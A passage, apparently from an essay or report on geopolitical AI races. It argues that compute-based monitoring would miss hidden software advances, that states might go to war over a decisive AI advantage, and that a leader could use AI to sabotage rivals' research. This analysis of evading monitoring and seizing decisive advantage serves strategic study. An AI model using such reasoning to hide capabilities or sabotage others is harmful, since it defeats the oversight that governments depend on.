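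Rivals can stop a leader only if they notice the danger before it can protect itself. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but a sudden improvement in software is not visible from outside. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for monitoring AI rely on measuring computing power, which would miss such an improvement. A leader that hid its best system could gain a large advantage without building anything visible to satellites. Rival governments would then have only months to discover the system, agree on what it meant and decide whether to risk a war.

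Governments might instead act too soon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that claims about a decisive advantage from AI are speculative, but that foreign governments might still be extremely worried by them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to a long tradition, going back to Thucydides, that treats shifts in power as a cause of war. The countries in such a race would have no higher authority to settle disputes between them, and a state that gained a decisive advantage could become that authority.

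The leader could sabotage its rivals' research too, and it would have more capable AI systems to do it with. Slowing its rivals would lengthen its lead in clock time even if it made no further progress itself. If it cut the rate at which they gained ideas from 1,000 a year to 100, its 300 hoarded ideas would again give it a three-year lead.
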